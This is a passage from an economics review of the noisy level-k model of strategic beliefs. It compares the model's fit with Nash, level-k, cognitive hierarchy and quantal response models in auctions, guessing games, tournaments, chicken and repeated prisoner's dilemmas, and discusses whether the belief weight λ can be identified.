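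### Auctions and guessing games

In the wallet game, Levin and Zhang find that a λ of 1 fits inexperienced bidders best and a λ of 0.75 fits experienced ones best. They measure fit by the average squared difference between actual and predicted bids.

| | Periods | Best λ | NLK error | Level-1 error | Nash error | Error of best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 1–18 | 1 | 2.085 | 2.085 | 2.897 | 1.899 |
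| Experienced | 19–42 | 0.75 | 0.834 | 0.922 | 1.171 | 0.745 |

The last column shows the best that any bidding rule of the form "a fixed amount plus a multiple of the signal" could do. With a single parameter, NLK achieves about 80 per cent of the possible improvement over Nash equilibrium in both groups.

The data don't determine λ very precisely. For experienced bidders, every value Levin and Zhang tried from 0.65 to 0.85 gives an error within about 1 per cent of the lowest. A cursed bidder with a χ of two thirds also bids exactly like an NLK bidder with a λ of 0.75, so the change with experience could mean that bidders came to expect fewer naive rivals, or that they learned to draw better conclusions from winning.

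Neither NLK nor the level-k model predicted guesses well in David Gill and Victoria Prowse's experiment with a three-player guessing game. First-round guesses averaged 42.9 among players who had scored high on a test of cognitive ability and 43.6 among those who had scored low. A level-1 player guesses about 28.6, and Levin and Zhang expect NLK players to guess no more than that. Even if every sophisticated player guessed 28.6, about two thirds of the population would have to be naive to produce averages this high. Nash equilibrium, which predicts 0, does much worse, and Levin and Zhang conclude that no model wins here.

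### A test on new data

All of these fits use a λ chosen to match the data being explained. Brünner (2020), in *Self-selection with non-equilibrium beliefs*, used data from one version of an experiment to predict behavior in another. The data came from an experiment by Tor Eriksson, Sabrina Teyssier and Marie-Claire Villeval in which two players compete in a tournament. Each chooses an effort from 0 to 100, and her output is her effort plus luck. The player with the higher output gets 96 and the other gets 45. An effort of x costs x²/150. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose 48.

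In the first version, everyone had to compete. In the second, players could instead work for a piece rate that paid as much as they would earn in the tournament's Nash equilibrium.

Brünner used the version of NLK with several types, in which a type-2 player thinks her opponent is either type 1 or type 2. Naive players choose an effort at random between 48 and 100, and λ is just below 1.

1. A type-1 player expects high effort from her opponent, so in the tournament she would choose an effort of only 10 and expect to earn 46.3. The piece rate offers 55.1, so she opts out.
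2. A type-2 player would choose 34 if she expected to face type 1. But when she finds an opponent in the tournament, she realises that he can't be type 1, since type 1 would have opted out.
3. She therefore concludes that he is her equal, and they both choose the Nash effort of 48.

A level-2 player in the level-k model never updates her belief, so she still chooses 34. Brünner estimated the share of each type from the first version and then predicted efforts in the second. The last column gives the typical size of the prediction errors, in units of effort.

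| | Average effort | Variance | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 61.6 | 258 | – |
| NLK with updating | 58.8 | 260 | 11.3 |
| Level-k without updating | 52.3 | 328 | 13.3 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 74.0 | 234 | 14.0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 48.1 | 813 | 20.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 48.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

NLK's lead over each of the others is statistically significant. This is good evidence that people update their beliefs about opponents, but we can learn little about λ from it, because as long as type-1 players opt out, a type-2 player draws the same conclusion for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

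The prediction also depends on the choice of naive strategy. No strategic player in the model aims above 48, so only the naive players push the predicted average above that level. Brünner gave them high efforts because many people in the first version had chosen more than 48, and reports that the main results don't depend much on the exact range.

### Can choices alone identify the belief weight?

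In chicken, different models can produce the same behaviour. The table shows how often the population as a whole can choose Dove under each model, if all players of the same type use the same strategy.

| Model | Possible frequency of Dove |
|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| NLK with λ = ρ | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| NLK with no naive players | 0 to 1/3 |
| NLK with λ and ρ both free | 0 to 1/2 |
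| Mix of level 1 and level 2 | 0 to 1 |

Suppose players choose Dove 43 per cent of the time. This fits an NLK population with a ρ of 0.8 and a λ of 0.5, or one where both are 0.87. It also fits a quantal response equilibrium with an η of 0.045, and a population where 43 per cent of players are at level 2 and the rest at level 1. More data from the same game wouldn't help us choose among these explanations. If Dove were much rarer than one third, we could at least rule out quantal response equilibrium and a correct λ.

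Data from several games can distinguish the models only if the parameters stay the same from one game to the next. However, the best-fitting λ ranges from 0 for chess players in the laboratory to 1 for inexperienced bidders. Levin and Zhang think this makes sense, because people should expect fewer naive opponents in simpler games and when their opponents have more experience. They call for estimates from similar games with similar players to test this.

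A sceptic could say that λ is just set to whatever value fits each data set. Goeree and García-Pola make this complaint about quantal response equilibrium and the level-k model, and it applies to NLK as well. They argue that researchers choose the error rule or the mix of levels after seeing the data, then present the best of a large set of predictions as a single precise one. They point out that in a game much like chicken, a mix of levels 1 and 2 can match any frequency.

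They propose that a theory should state the whole set of outcomes it allows, so that we can judge it by how small that set is as well as by how often it is right. In their experiment, their theory's sets covered 5 per cent of the possible outcomes and captured 58 per cent of choices. In chicken, NLK with no naive players rules out two thirds of the possible frequencies, which is a fairly sharp prediction by the same standard. With λ and ρ both free, it rules out only half.

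### Asking people what they believe

If λ is a belief, we should be able to measure it by asking people. Their answers would be of little use if they couldn't act on their beliefs, but most people can, at least in a simple case. In an experiment in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 people each played a guessing game against nine computer players that they knew were choosing uniformly at random, and 59 gave the best response.

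People also seem to reason at lower levels when they doubt their opponents' rationality. In the experiment reported in *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, people showed higher levels of reasoning against computers they knew to be fully rational than against other people. This fits a positive λ, but it doesn't show that people expect naive players to choose at random.

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured people's beliefs and choices several times in each of a series of two-player games, without giving feedback. They then calculated what people would have chosen if they had always best-responded to their stated beliefs, and what they would have chosen if their beliefs had been correct but they still made errors. Both differed considerably from the actual choices. A model that relies only on wrong beliefs, like NLK, or only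 on errors, like quantal response equilibrium, will therefore leave out part of what drives people's choices.

*Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on beliefs. In the experiment, 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing opponents. At the start of each, they chose one of ten strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and accurate answers earned more money.

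Choices alone could not reveal λ in this experiment. When the reward for mutual cooperation was low, always defecting was the best response both to uniform play and to an opponent who always defects. So for any λ, there is an NLK equilibrium in which every sophisticated player always defects. Their beliefs would still depend on λ. A player with a λ of 1 would give each strategy a probability of 10 per cent. With a λ of 0.5, she would give 55 per cent to always defecting and 5 per cent to each of the others.

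Both patterns appear in the data. Gill and Rosokha used an algorithm to group students with similar beliefs. The groups whose typical belief was close to uniform had 187 students in the first game and 113 in the last. We would expect this decline if λ falls with experience.

A group of 30 students in the first game, and a group of 32 in the last, had a typical belief that assigned a probability of 50 per cent to always defecting and between 2 and 10 per cent to each of the other strategies. This is very close to the belief of an NLK player with a λ of about one half. It could also be the belief of a level-2 player who is unsure of her prediction, which is closer to how Gill and Rosokha interpret such beliefs.

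They checked whether each student's choice and belief together fitted level 1 or level 2, with some allowance for error. They did not test NLK. In the first game and again in the last, about a third of the students fitted neither level. Many others fitted both, because the allowance was wide enough for the two levels to overlap.
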